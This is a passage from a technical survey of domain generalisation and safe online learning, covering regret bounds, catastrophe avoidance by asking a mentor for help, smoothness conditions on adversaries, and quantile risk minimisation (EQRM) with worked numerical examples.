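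Extrapolation would become computationally hard again if only each domain's average risk had to be strongly convex, and not the loss on each data point. Domain 1 in the stable-set construction could then be a mixture of domain 2 and a third probability distribution whose risk is the Motzkin–Straus function. Weighting domain 1 by 1 + c and domain 2 by −c would recover that third distribution exactly, with no negative probabilities. So whether extrapolation is computationally hard for real domains depends partly on whether the loss is convex for each example, which it usually isn't for neural networks.

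Rosenfeld and colleagues leave open which model of extrapolation is correct or most useful. They take their results as strong evidence that reweighting the given domains may be the wrong way to study generalisation to new domains, though it may suit shifts between known subpopulations. Pooled training is optimal in this model but often fails in practice, so they suspect that real shifts have structure that this model lacks. They propose studying the same game with other restrictions on the adversary.

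## When is low regret the right guarantee?

A learner with sublinear regret eventually does as well on average as the best fixed predictor. After T rounds, the gap between their average losses is the regret divided by T. In the example with two parabolas, where regret is at most 1 + ln T, the gap after 1,000 rounds is below 0.008. The learner does not need to predict which domains will come. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that if the domains are random draws from a meta-distribution, the learner's average loss also converges to the lowest average risk that a fixed predictor can have under that distribution. In that case, low regret is a version of the average-case objective and has the same weakness, because it does not show how risk is spread across domains.

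The low-regret guarantee depends on the learner finding out each round's risk function before the next round begins, and on a bad round doing no damage beyond its own loss. A hospital network that confirms its diagnoses within weeks might come close to meeting these conditions. A remote clinic that never finds out which of its diagnoses were right does not meet the first. The second is a problem wherever mistakes can be fatal, because better predictions next year can't help a patient who died of a missed pneumonia.

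### Disasters that barely raise regret

Suppose, in the earlier example of two domains with risks θ² and (θ − 1)², that the first 999 rounds all bring the first domain and round 1,000 brings the second. Pooled training starts at θ = 0.5, moves to 0 after one round and loses nothing more until round 1,000. It then loses 1, the most it can lose with θ between 0 and 1, but its regret rises only from 0.250 to 0.251. The best fixed predictor in hindsight, θ = 0.001, also loses 0.998 in that round, so almost none of the learner's loss there counts as regret. Yet domain generalisation is meant to handle a new domain unlike all the earlier ones.

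Regret bounds also allow failures that a fixed predictor would have avoided. Suppose a loss of 1 means that every prediction at a hospital is wrong, and that some fixed predictor never errs. A regret bound of √T after T hospitals then allows the learner to get every prediction wrong at 31 of the first 1,000 hospitals and 100 of the first 10,000. The permitted share of failures falls from about 3 to 1 per cent, but the permitted number keeps growing with T.

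If the best fixed predictor is poor, a learner with zero regret is equally poor. Suppose that the two kinds of clinic described earlier, which see the same images but record opposite labels, alternate. Every fixed predictor then has an average error rate of one half over any even number of rounds, so a learner that tosses a coin for each patient has zero expected regret. A learner that noticed the alternation could make no errors, and its regret after 100 rounds would be −50.

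Rosenfeld and colleagues use a fixed predictor as the baseline because otherwise the learner would face the same one-round game every time, and its best strategy against a worst-case adversary would be to repeat the cautious one-round solution forever. They argue that real shifts are rarely adversarial, so a learner that keeps encountering the same difficult domain should adapt to it, even if this occasionally leads to a preventable loss. They accept that one-round worst-case analysis suits safety-critical uses in which a tiny mistake is fatal, and they offer the repeated game as a supplement to it. Their clearest case for regret is gradual drift. This division seems fair, but some applications belong to both categories. A surgical robot, for example, has to improve with experience but must avoid the mistakes from which online learners usually learn.

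### When a mistake cannot be undone

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) changes the objective for such cases. It defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, and a round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is then the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds.

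Ordinary regret rates are far too weak on this scale. If a regret of ln T is spread evenly over T = 1,000 rounds, each round carries a 0.7 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the chance of surviving them all is about 0.1 per cent. With a regret of √T, that chance is effectively zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for subconstant regret, meaning that the total, not just the average, goes to zero as the horizon T grows. Accumulated risk cannot fall within a single run, but the total can be smaller for runs with a longer horizon because the learner knows T and sets its level of caution accordingly.

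No learner can achieve this by trial and error. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. As in the scanner marks example with its two possible worlds, nothing the learner has seen tells it which is which, and here it cannot undo its choice after trying one.

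Their remedy is a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a robotic surgeon. When the learner asks, the mentor shows what to do with the current input. The learner never observes payoffs, because in reality one sees whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It should end up nearly as safe as the mentor while asking in a vanishing share of rounds, so it must carry advice over from one input to another. The assumption that permits this is local generalisation:

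$$\big|\mu(x,\pi(x)) - \mu(x,\pi(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\|,$$

where μ is the payoff, π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and L is a constant. Using the mentor's advice for a similar input x′ costs little. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, for instance, probably call for the same response.

Local generalisation is not enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that for any learner that asks in a vanishing share of rounds, there is a problem where the mentor is perfectly safe but the learner's chance of survival tends to zero. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the interval is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions, chosen at random independently of the other sections, is safe. The other action is harmless at the section's edges and carries a risk of 1 in 20,000 at its centre, the most that local generalisation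 allows. A learner that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds gets advice in at most a tenth of the sections. Elsewhere it guesses and is wrong about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive theorem avoids this problem by restricting how complicated the mentor can be. It assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that has either finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with smooth inputs. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force even when some policy in the class fits every label. Inputs are smooth if no set of them ever has more than 1/σ times its probability under a fixed baseline distribution. These conditions are standard for online learning without catastrophes, so given a mentor and local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe is in principle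 no harder than ordinary online learning.

The algorithm runs an ordinary online learner that proposes an action. If the mentor has recommended the same action for an input within a distance ε of the current one, the algorithm follows the proposal, and otherwise it asks. The online learner keeps the number of mistakes low and the distance rule keeps each mistake cheap. In the 2025 version, for inputs with n coordinates and ε = T^{−1/(n+1)}, the product of the two is

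$$\underbrace{T^{\frac{1}{2n+2}}}_{\text{mistakes}}\times\underbrace{L\,T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}}}_{\text{cost of each}} \;=\; L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}},$$

leaving out logarithms and constants. The share of rounds with a question shrinks at the same rate, T^{−1/(2n+2)}. For a million rounds this factor is 0.03 with one coordinate but 0.53 with ten, so a learner with even ten-dimensional inputs would spend about half its time asking. The number of questions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

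The 2025 paper also lets actions change which situations arise later, and adds ordinary rewards to the objective. In this setting, a comparator can make a bad learner look good in another way. Some earlier definitions of regret compare the learner with a reference policy in the situations the learner has reached, so a learner that has entered Hell looks optimal because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead let the mentor and the learner each follow their own path from the same start, so a learner in Hell has a regret of T − 1 against a mentor in Heaven. They prove that the same algorithm makes this regret sublinear by showing that it is at most T + 1 times the total risk in the catastrophe game, which is why their proof needs the total risk to shrink to zero.

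### From unfamiliar inputs to AI safety

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, argues for applying these results to AI safety. Developers presumably would not deploy a system that behaved badly in training, so if a deployed system does harm, the likely cause is a difference between the training and deployment environments. The agenda gives the pneumonia study as one example. More training cannot remove every such difference. If a robot learned to make coffee on uncluttered counters, nothing in its training indicates whether breaking a vase is good, bad or neutral. The agenda concludes that a system should recognise unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or fall back on a safe action.

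Plaut lists exceptions, including failures that were present in training but too rare to notice, and harm from the interaction of several systems that are each safe alone. One objection is that a system with bad goals would not ask for help. Plaut replies that asking for help is meant to be part of how developers train a system, not a way to catch one that already has bad goals. This limit is reasonable, but it means the theorems do not address deception, because they describe an algorithm that asks whenever its rule requires it.

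A more immediate weakness is that the rule needs exact distances between situations, which in effect requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. An experiment that Plaut reports suggests that such a detector is far off. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level collected it about 95 per cent of the time. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. The researchers then let agents hand control to an expert. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level, perhaps because a small yellow object in a new place was too subtle a change for them to detect.

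Without a mentor, a learner can still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that chooses in each round between doing nothing, for a reward of zero, and following a trained policy, whose reward may be arbitrarily negative far from familiar inputs. If rewards change gradually and inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, a learner that explores outwards from familiar inputs has sublinear regret. If every input is far from the familiar ones, no learner can achieve sublinear regret, because there is no safe place to start exploring.

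### Which adversaries can a learner keep up with?

Smoothness, one of the conditions in the mentor theorem, limits the adversary rather than how bad a mistake can be. In *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025) ask how much the adversary must be limited. (This is Moïse Blanchard, not the Blanchard who worked on marginal transfer learning.) In each round, the adversary picks an input distribution from a fixed family 𝒰 and an input is drawn from it. The learner predicts a label of 0 or 1, then sees the true label. The learner is compared with the best classifier in some class. Each mistake has a loss of 1, and convexity is not assumed.

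If 𝒰 contains every distribution, even threshold rules on the interval from 0 to 1 are unlearnable. The adversary presents the input 0.5 and declares the learner's prediction wrong. The true threshold must then lie in an interval of length one half, and the adversary presents the midpoint of that interval next. A deterministic learner errs in every round, even though some threshold fits all the labels. A learner that guesses at random errs half the time. The class has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension.

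Now suppose that 𝒰 contains only distributions with density at most 10, so the adversary can no longer concentrate inputs at a single point. Once the learner has narrowed the threshold to an interval of length 0.001, an input falls in that interval with probability at most 1 per cent, and the learner knows the label of every input outside it. Thresholds are therefore learnable against this family.

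The general condition of Blanchard and Kpotufe extends this reasoning to any class. For a fixed probability ε, a set of labelled examples has level 0 if some classifier in the class fits it. It has level j if some distribution in 𝒰 gives probability at least ε to inputs that can be added to the set with either label and leave a set of level j − 1. The level is the number of further mistakes the adversary can plan for. The class is learnable against an adversary that reacts to the learner exactly when the levels have a finite maximum for every ε above zero. In the noise-free case, the learner predicts whichever label would leave the higher level, so a mistake usually lowers the level.

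For thresholds with density at most 10 and ε = 0.01, the inputs the adversary relies on must fill a stretch of length 0.001, with enough room on each side for the remaining levels. Level j therefore needs an interval twice as long as level j − 1 does, plus 0.001, for a total length of 0.001 × (2^j − 1). Since the whole interval has length 1, the highest possible level is 9. If the adversary may use single points, the inputs need no minimum length and the number of levels is unlimited.

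This condition depends on the pair of class and family. Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, ask which families allow learning for every class of finite VC dimension. The answer is those that are generalised smooth, meaning that some baseline distribution μ₀ and some function ρ satisfy

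$$\mu(A) \le \rho\big(\mu_0(A)\big) \quad\text{for every } \mu\in\mathcal{U} \text{ and every set } A,$$

where ρ(z) goes to zero with z. Ordinary smoothness is the case ρ(z) = z/σ. An equivalent test is to count how many non-overlapping regions can each have probability at least ε under some member of the family. This is the fragmentation number M(ε), and it must be finite for every ε.

In the moving-threshold example, each domain is a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean m. If m can be any number, the family is not generalised smooth, because there are infinitely many separate intervals of length 2 that each hold 68 per cent of some domain's inputs. If m stays between −10 and 10, the family is generalised smooth, because there is a single baseline distribution for which no domain gives any set more than about nine times its baseline probability.

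Infinite fragmentation is fatal because the adversary can replay the threshold game with regions in place of points. It arranges the infinitely many regions in an order that always has another region between any two, and repeatedly aims at one in the middle of those still in doubt. An input lands there with probability of order ε, so the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T. In the other direction, when the fragmentation numbers are finite, a learner that knows 𝒰 has regret of at most order

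$$\sqrt{d\,T\,\ln\!\big(T\,M(\varepsilon)\big)} + \varepsilon T$$

for any ε, where d is the VC dimension. Merely driving the average number of mistakes to zero on threshold-like classes thus already requires a family for which such bounds hold on every class of finite VC dimension. The learner need not know the family either. Pooled training has sublinear regret if some classifier in the class fits every label, and a more elaborate algorithm covers the remaining cases.

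Interpolation between N given domains always passes this test. Each domain can contain at most 1/ε separate regions of probability ε, and mixing domains adds none, so M(ε) is at most N/ε. Rosenfeld and colleagues obtained sublinear regret for curved losses, and this bound gives sublinear regret for plain classification errors too, although it grows faster, at about √T.

But generalised smoothness restricts only the inputs. The two kinds of clinic with opposite labels have the same input distribution, so they satisfy the condition trivially, yet the best fixed classifier is wrong half the time. The condition therefore ensures that a learner can achieve low regret against its comparator, but not that the comparator is accurate.

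### Worst-case guarantees for known distributions

Low regret can also help achieve a worst-case guarantee. In multi-distribution learning, a learner may request labelled examples from any of k known sources and must find a predictor whose risk on the worst source is within a small margin ε of the lowest possible. This is the same objective as in group DRO, but the number of examples needed is also counted. Estimating every classifier's risk on every source separately would take about kd/ε² examples, where d is again the VC dimension.

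Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, save examples by treating the problem as a game that the learner plays against itself. In each round one player picks a classifier h_t and the other picks weights λ_t on the sources, putting more weight on those where the classifiers have done badly. Suppose each player's average regret is at most ε. Then for every source i,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t} R_i(h_t) \;\le\; \frac1T\sum_{t} R_{\lambda_t}(h_t)+\varepsilon \;\le\; \min_h\max_j R_j(h)+2\varepsilon.$$

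The left inequality holds because the weights did nearly as well as putting all the weight on source i in every round. The right one holds because the classifiers did nearly as well as the best single classifier on the average of the mixtures, and that classifier's risk on any mixture is at most its risk on the worst source. Choosing one of the h_t at random for each prediction therefore gives nearly the best worst-case risk. The rounds here are only steps in the computation, so poor performance in one of them does no harm.

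Examples requested for one source also help choose a classifier for the others. Peng (2024) and Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that about (k + d)/ε² examples are enough for k sources and a VC dimension of d, up to lower-order factors. With 100 sources and a VC dimension of 100, the number of examples is proportional to k + d = 200 instead of kd = 10,000.

The guarantee covers the k sources and their mixtures, but not a source outside them, such as hospital B with its unmarked images. In multi-distribution learning, an extra hospital adds a requirement and so raises the number of samples needed. In domain generalisation, an extra hospital instead gives the learner evidence about how to predict at an unseen one, provided that some assumption connects the hospitals it has seen to the new one.

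## How does probable domain generalisation use the shifts seen in training?

Like Blanchard and colleagues, Eastwood and colleagues assume that all hospitals are independent draws from one meta-distribution Q. They aim for low risk in a chosen share of new domains, which they call probable domain generalisation. Their learner uses the variation in a predictor's risk among the training hospitals, rather than unlabelled inputs from the new hospital. Suppose we fix a predictor in advance and test it at a hundred randomly drawn hospitals. The chance that its risk is higher at the next hospital than at all hundred is at most 1 in 101, because each of the 101 is equally likely to have the highest risk. This bound holds whatever makes the hospitals differ.

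### From shifts to a distribution of risks

A predictor f generalises with risk t at level α if

$$\Pr_{D\sim Q}\big[R_D(f)\le t\big]\ge\alpha.$$

For example, a predictor whose error rate is at most 8 per cent at 95 per cent of hospitals generalises with risk 0.08 at level 0.95. For a given f and α, the smallest such t is the α-quantile of the predictor's risk,

$$q_f(\alpha)=\inf\big\{t:\Pr_{D\sim Q}[R_D(f)\le t]\ge\alpha\big\}.$$

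Quantile risk minimisation (QRM) fixes α and chooses the predictor with the lowest q_f(α).

Hospitals differ in their scanners, patients, staff and record-keeping, and Q covers all these differences at once. Nobody could write Q down, and thirty hospitals are far too few to estimate it. But once f is fixed, each hospital has a single risk. The distribution of these risks, called the risk distribution, is one-dimensional, and thirty hospitals give thirty draws from it. A new scanner and an older patient population count as the same shift if they raise the risk by the same amount. The learner therefore doesn't have to assume that the shifts are of a particular type, such as covariate shifts or label shifts. However, it has to estimate a new risk distribution every time the predictor changes, and it can't tell from that distribution which kinds of hospital have high risks.

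At α = 1, QRM becomes the worst-case problem, except that it may ignore a set of domains with total probability zero. This exception disappears if risk varies continuously with the domain and Q gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every domain, for example when each domain is a rotation angle drawn uniformly from a range.

At α = 0.5, the objective is the median risk. It coincides with the average-case objective if the mean and median risk are equal for every predictor in the class. This holds for symmetric risk distributions but generally not for skewed ones. For example, a predictor with risk 0.10 in nine domains out of ten and 0.90 in the tenth has a median risk of 0.10 and a mean risk of 0.18.

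Control theorists have long required designs to work with high probability rather than in every case, to avoid making them overly cautious. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents QRM alongside a similar relaxation for perturbed inputs, where a classifier has to withstand most small changes to an image instead of all of them.

### The EQRM algorithm

Since Q is unknown, the empirical version of QRM, called EQRM, estimates the quantile from the N training domains. It repeats four steps:

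1. Compute the current predictor's average loss R̂_i on each training domain.
2. Estimate the risk distribution from these N numbers.
3. Find the α-quantile q̂ of the estimated distribution.
4. Change the predictor's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers q̂ fastest.

The usual choice for step 2 is a kernel density estimate, which centres a normal curve of width h on each observed risk and averages the curves. The estimated probability that a new domain has risk at most t is then

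$$\hat F(t)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\hat R_i}{h}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The width h is called the bandwidth. Step 3 solves F̂(q̂) = α by repeatedly halving an interval that contains the answer.

Differentiating that equation shows what step 4 does:

$$\nabla\hat q=\sum_{i} w_i\nabla\hat R_i+\bar z\,\nabla h.$$

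The weights w_i sum to 1 and are largest for domains whose risk is close to q̂, and z̄ is the weighted average of (q̂ − R̂_i)/h. The sum lowers the risk in domains near the quantile. When z̄ is positive, the other term reduces the bandwidth, which pulls the risks together if the bandwidth is proportional to their standard deviation.

In their neural network experiments, Eastwood and colleagues begin with ordinary pooled training and later switch to minimising the quantile, often with a lower learning rate.

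### Why smooth the observed risks?

The simplest estimate of the risk distribution gives each of the N observed risks probability 1/N, so none of its quantiles exceeds the largest training risk. When α is above 1 − 1/N, the α-quantile equals the largest training risk, and minimising it is the same as group DRO. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) applies this objective to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

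The largest training risk can underestimate a high quantile. If ties are impossible, a predictor fixed in advance has a 1 in 11 chance of doing worse in a new domain than in any of ten earlier ones. Smoothing allows for this because the normal curve centred on the largest risk extends beyond it. For any positive bandwidth, the estimated quantile goes to infinity as α approaches 1.

How far it extends at a given α depends on the bandwidth. Eastwood and colleagues use two rules from the statistics literature:

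$$h=\left(\frac{4}{3N}\right)^{1/5}\hat\sigma \qquad\text{or}\qquad h=N^{-1/5}\min\!\left(\hat\sigma,\ \frac{\text{IQR}}{1.34}\right).$$

Here σ̂ is the sample standard deviation of the N risks, and the IQR, or interquartile range, is the width of the range containing their middle half. The left formula is the Gaussian-optimal rule, designed for normally distributed data, and the right formula is Silverman's rule, which is less sensitive to outliers. In their trials, Silverman's rule worked very well, the Gaussian-optimal rule worked well, and using the median distance between risks worked poorly.

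A handful of training domains contains almost no information about risks above the largest one observed, so the choice of bandwidth amounts to an assumption about that tail. A stronger assumption is that the whole risk distribution is normal. The estimated quantile is then

$$\hat q_f(\alpha)=\hat\mu_f+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma_f,$$

where μ̂_f is the mean of the N risks and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

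### Ten domains and two predictors

Suppose predictor A has risk 0.10 in nine training domains and 0.90 in the tenth, while predictor B has risk 0.25 in all ten. B's risks do not vary, so every estimator puts all of B's quantiles at 0.25. A's risks have a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.253.

| Estimator | A's 0.8-quantile | Choice at α = 0.8 | A's 0.99-quantile | Level above which B wins |
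|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw risks | 0.10 | A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Kernel density, Silverman's rule | 0.10 | A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Kernel density, Gaussian-optimal rule | 0.31 | B | 1.12 | 0.73 |
| Normal distribution | 0.39 | B | 0.77 | 0.61 |

So fixing α at 0.8 does not determine which predictor to deploy. Silverman's rule gives the same result as the raw quantile because A's middle five risks are identical, which makes the interquartile range, and therefore the bandwidth, zero. The Gaussian-optimal rule gives a bandwidth of 0.169, which raises the quantile above 0.25.

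The normal estimate of A's risk is the highest of the estimates at level 0.8 but the lowest at 0.99, where it is below a risk that has already occurred, because no normal curve fits nine equal risks and one outlier. The kernel estimate of 1.12 is impossible if the risk is an error rate, which cannot exceed 1.

If the ten domains matched Q exactly, the raw quantile would be right and A would be the better choice at level 0.8. But a sample of ten can easily be unrepresentative. If A failed in a quarter of all domains, its true 0.8-quantile would be 0.90, but there would be a 24 per cent chance of seeing at most one failure in ten draws. Smoothing offers some protection against this.

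With 1,000 domains in the same proportions, the Gaussian-optimal kernel estimate falls to 0.18 and leads to choosing A. The normal estimate stays at 0.38 and still leads to choosing B, because more data doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the distribution's shape.

The bandwidth also affects how much weight each domain gets in training. With h fixed at 0.169, the domain where A fails would have a weight of only 0.0005 in EQRM's gradient at level 0.8, because its risk is far from the quantile. When the bandwidth depends on the standard deviation, that domain's weight is 0.26, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

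### What the convergence theorem requires

EQRM picks the predictor with the lowest estimated quantile, so it tends to favour predictors whose estimates are too low. A guarantee must therefore hold for all predictors in the class at once. Eastwood and colleagues summarise theirs as follows. With N domains and n examples in each, with high probability,

$$\sup_f\big|q_f(\alpha-\varepsilon_2)-\hat q_f(\alpha)\big|\le\varepsilon_1,$$

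where ε₁ goes to zero as n grows and ε₂ goes to zero as N grows. The error from having finitely many patients affects the risk, and the error from having finitely many hospitals affects the level. Suppose ε₁ is 0.01, ε₂ is 0.05 and the estimated 0.9-quantile is 0.12. Then the predictor's risk is at most 0.13 in at least 85 per cent of new domains. More patients per hospital would bring 0.13 closer to 0.12, but they would not raise the 85 per cent.

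The theorem shifts the level because a small change in level can change the quantile sharply. If a predictor has risk 0.10 in exactly 80 per cent of domains and 0.90 in the rest, its 0.8-quantile is 0.10 but its 0.801-quantile is 0.90. No realistic sample of domains is large enough to distinguish those two levels.

The full version of the theorem is one-sided. For a kernel density estimate, it states that every f satisfies

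$$q_f(\alpha-\text{bias}-\varepsilon)\le\hat q_f(\alpha)+t_n,$$

except with probability at most δ + 8K exp(−Nε²/64). This is the direction that matters for safety, since it limits how far the estimate can understate the risk. It requires several things:

- The domains are independent draws from Q.
- Within each domain, the average loss on n examples understates the risk of any predictor in the class by at most t_n, with high probability. Ordinary learning theory supplies such bounds.
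- A finite number K of curves is enough to approximate every estimated risk distribution that could arise. Smoothing ensures this by ruling out very irregular curves.
- The smoothing itself does not distort the true risk distribution much. The term "bias" measures this distortion.

Even with K = 1, the theorem requires about 32,500 domains to keep the exponential term below 5 per cent when ε is 0.1. It is therefore better evidence that EQRM works in the limit than a guide for a study with ten hospitals.

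The theorem also doesn't quite match the algorithm. To bound the bias of kernel estimates, Eastwood and colleagues assume that every predictor's true risk distribution is smooth and use the same bandwidth for all predictors, but EQRM uses a different bandwidth for each. The smoothness assumption fails for a predictor with the same risk in every domain, because its risk distribution is concentrated at a single point. EQRM approaches such predictors when α is close to 1.

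### Equal risks as α approaches 1

The normal estimate multiplies the standard deviation of the domain risks by Φ⁻¹(α), which is 0 at α = 0.5, 0.84 at 0.8 and 2.33 at 0.99, and grows without limit as α approaches 1. With this estimate, EQRM minimises the mean of the domain risks at α = 0.5. At higher values of α, it favours predictors whose risks vary less between domains, even if their mean risk is higher.

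This objective is closely related to the adversary of Krueger and colleagues, which can give domains negative weights. The normal estimate is the largest weighted sum of the N risks over weights that sum to 1 and lie within a distance of Φ⁻¹(α)/√(N − 1) from equal weights. For predictor A, once α exceeds about 0.998, the adversary's weights on the nine easy domains become negative and the estimate exceeds A's largest training risk.

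An invariant-risk predictor has the same risk in almost every domain. It is minimal if no other invariant-risk predictor in the class has a lower risk. Eastwood and colleagues prove that EQRM approaches such a predictor as α goes to 1, provided that the class contains one and that risks cannot be arbitrarily negative. For the normal estimate the proof is short. Let f₀ have risk r₀ in every domain, and suppose that no risk is negative. The predictor that EQRM selects scores no worse than f₀, so

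$$\hat\mu+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma\le r_0, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \hat\sigma\le\frac{r_0}{\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)}.$$

As α approaches 1, the standard deviation goes to zero, while the mean stays at or below r₀.

For kernel estimates, the same argument shows that the bandwidth goes to zero. The risks become equal only if a small bandwidth implies a small standard deviation, which is true under the Gaussian-optimal rule but not under Silverman's. For example, Silverman's rule gives predictor A a bandwidth of zero even though the standard deviation is 0.253.

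Both results concern the training domains and assume that the learner knows its exact risk in each. Equal risk at ten hospitals is evidence, but not proof, of equal risk at an eleventh.

The guarantee also tightens very slowly as α approaches 1. If r₀ is 0.25, a level of 0.99 still allows a standard deviation of 0.107. To guarantee a standard deviation of at most 0.01, Φ⁻¹(α) has to reach 25, which puts α within about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸ of 1. Eastwood and colleagues did try extreme levels, from 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, on coloured digits with two training domains. At these levels α is really a penalty weight and can no longer be meaningfully interpreted as a share of new domains.

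V-REx, the variance-based method of Krueger and colleagues, also penalises unequal risks. It minimises Nμ̂ + βσ̂², where β is the penalty weight. After division by N, this has the same value as the normal version of EQRM if

$$\beta=\frac{N\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)}{\hat\sigma}.$$

For predictor A at α = 0.8, β would be about 33. For a predictor with a tenth of A's spread, β would be about 333, so no single β reproduces a given α for all predictors. As the risks converge, the same small reduction in their standard deviation lowers the V-REx penalty by less and less, but it always lowers the EQRM penalty by the same amount. As β goes to infinity, V-REx approaches a minimal invariant-risk predictor under the same assumptions.

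### When equal risk identifies the causes

Equal risk can reveal which inputs cause the label. An input that the label affects may be an excellent predictor in one domain and a poor one in another, for instance because hospitals measure it with different precision. The rule by which the causes produce the label may be more stable. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the causal predictor is the only minimal invariant-risk predictor under five conditions:

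1. The label is a linear function of the observed inputs plus noise, Y = b·X + W, where b contains the causal coefficients.
2. The class consists of linear predictors.
3. The loss is the squared error.
4. The risk of the causal predictor is the same in every domain.
5. The domains differ enough to rule out every other set of coefficients.

To make the last condition precise, let b̂ be any other coefficients and write Δ = b − b̂. The risk of b̂ in domain i is

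$$R_i(\hat b)=\mathbb{E}_i\big[(\Delta\cdot X)^2\big]+2\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[W\,(\Delta\cdot X)\big]+\mathbb{E}_i\big[W^2\big].$$

The last term is the risk of the causal predictor, which is constant by condition 4. A minimal invariant-risk predictor must therefore make the sum of the other two terms the same in all domains and no greater than zero. By condition 5, only Δ = 0 does this.

Because of the middle term, a predictor that uses effects of the label Y can have a lower risk than the causal one, since those effects are correlated with the label's noise W. Condition 5 holds if this advantage varies enough between domains. Eastwood and colleagues work out one case in which it holds if each effect of Y is shifted or fixed in at least one domain and the remaining inputs are not perfectly correlated. The corresponding theorem of Krueger and colleagues requires three separate interventions on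 every input.

Condition 4 is restrictive. For example, it fails if some hospitals record diagnoses less reliably than others, because the causal predictor then has a higher risk at those hospitals.

### One cause and one effect

Eastwood and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two inputs:

$$X_1=N_1,\qquad Y=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2.$$

X₁ might be exposure to a pollutant, Y the severity of a disease and X₂ the result of a blood test that the disease affects. The three noise terms are independent and normal with mean zero. N₁ has variance 1 and N_Y has variance 2 in every domain. The variance of N₂, σ₂², differs between domains, as it would if laboratories used instruments of different quality. The standard deviation σ₂ follows a lognormal distribution with parameters 0 and 0.5, which I take to be the mean and standard deviation of ln σ₂.

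A predictor b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ has risk

$$(b_1+b_2-1)^2+2\,(b_2-1)^2+b_2^2\,\sigma_2^2.$$

The causal predictor, with coefficients 1 and 0, has risk 2 in every domain. For any b₂, the best b₁ is 1 − b₂. With this b₁, the risk rises with σ₂², so the α-quantile of the risk is its value when σ₂² equals its own α-quantile, s_α. Minimising this quantile over b₂ gives the exact QRM solution, b₂ = 2/(2 + s_α).

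| Level α | Coefficient of the cause | Coefficient of the effect | Median risk | 0.99-quantile of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 2.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| Approaching 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

As α rises, the predictor relies less on the blood test, so it performs worse in typical hospitals but better in those with poor instruments. The causal predictor is the best choice only in the limit. For 90 per cent of hospitals, another predictor can guarantee a risk of at most 1.29, compared with 2.00 for the causal predictor.

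The example also shows why α = 0.5 need not match the average case. The distribution of σ₂² is skewed, with a median of 1 and a mean of 1.65. The predictor with the lowest average risk is therefore the QRM solution for α = 0.69.

Eastwood and colleagues ran EQRM on 1,000 simulated domains with 200,000 examples each. For each quantile of test risk, the predictor trained at the matching α did best, and the coefficients approached 1 and 0 as α approached 1. With fewer domains, the estimated quantiles were less accurate.

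The result changes if a different source of noise varies between domains.

| Variance that differs between domains | Minimal invariant-risk predictor |
|---|---|
| Noise in the effect, N₂ | Uses only the cause |
| Noise in the label, N_Y | Uses only the effect |
| The cause, N₁ | Uses both |
| Both N_Y and N₂ | Does not exist |

When only N₁ varies, Eastwood and colleagues' risk formula gives a lower risk for a mixture of the cause and the effect than for either alone, although their appendix says to use only the one with less noise. If N_Y has variance 2 and N₂ has variance 1, the cause alone has risk 2 and the effect alone has risk 1, while coefficients of 1/3 on the cause and 2/3 on the effect give a risk of 2/3 in every domain. The mixture's lower risk doesn't contradict the theorem, because condition 5 fails here.

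When the label noise N_Y varies across domains, looking for equal risks favours the effect-only predictor over the causal one. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a prediction function that is the same across domains, can still find the causal predictor. Which predictor is preferable depends on the purpose. The causal predictor explains the disease, but its risk grows without limit as the variance of N_Y increases, whereas the risk of the effect-only predictor stays at the variance of N₂.

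*Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) proposes another way to find stable coefficients. It assumes that a certain quantile of the label, given a particular subset of the inputs, follows the same linear rule in every domain, and it tries to identify both the subset and the rule. Despite the similar name, the method is not a version of QRM, because its quantiles describe how labels vary within a domain, while QRM's describe how a predictor's risk varies between domains.

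### Who should choose the level?

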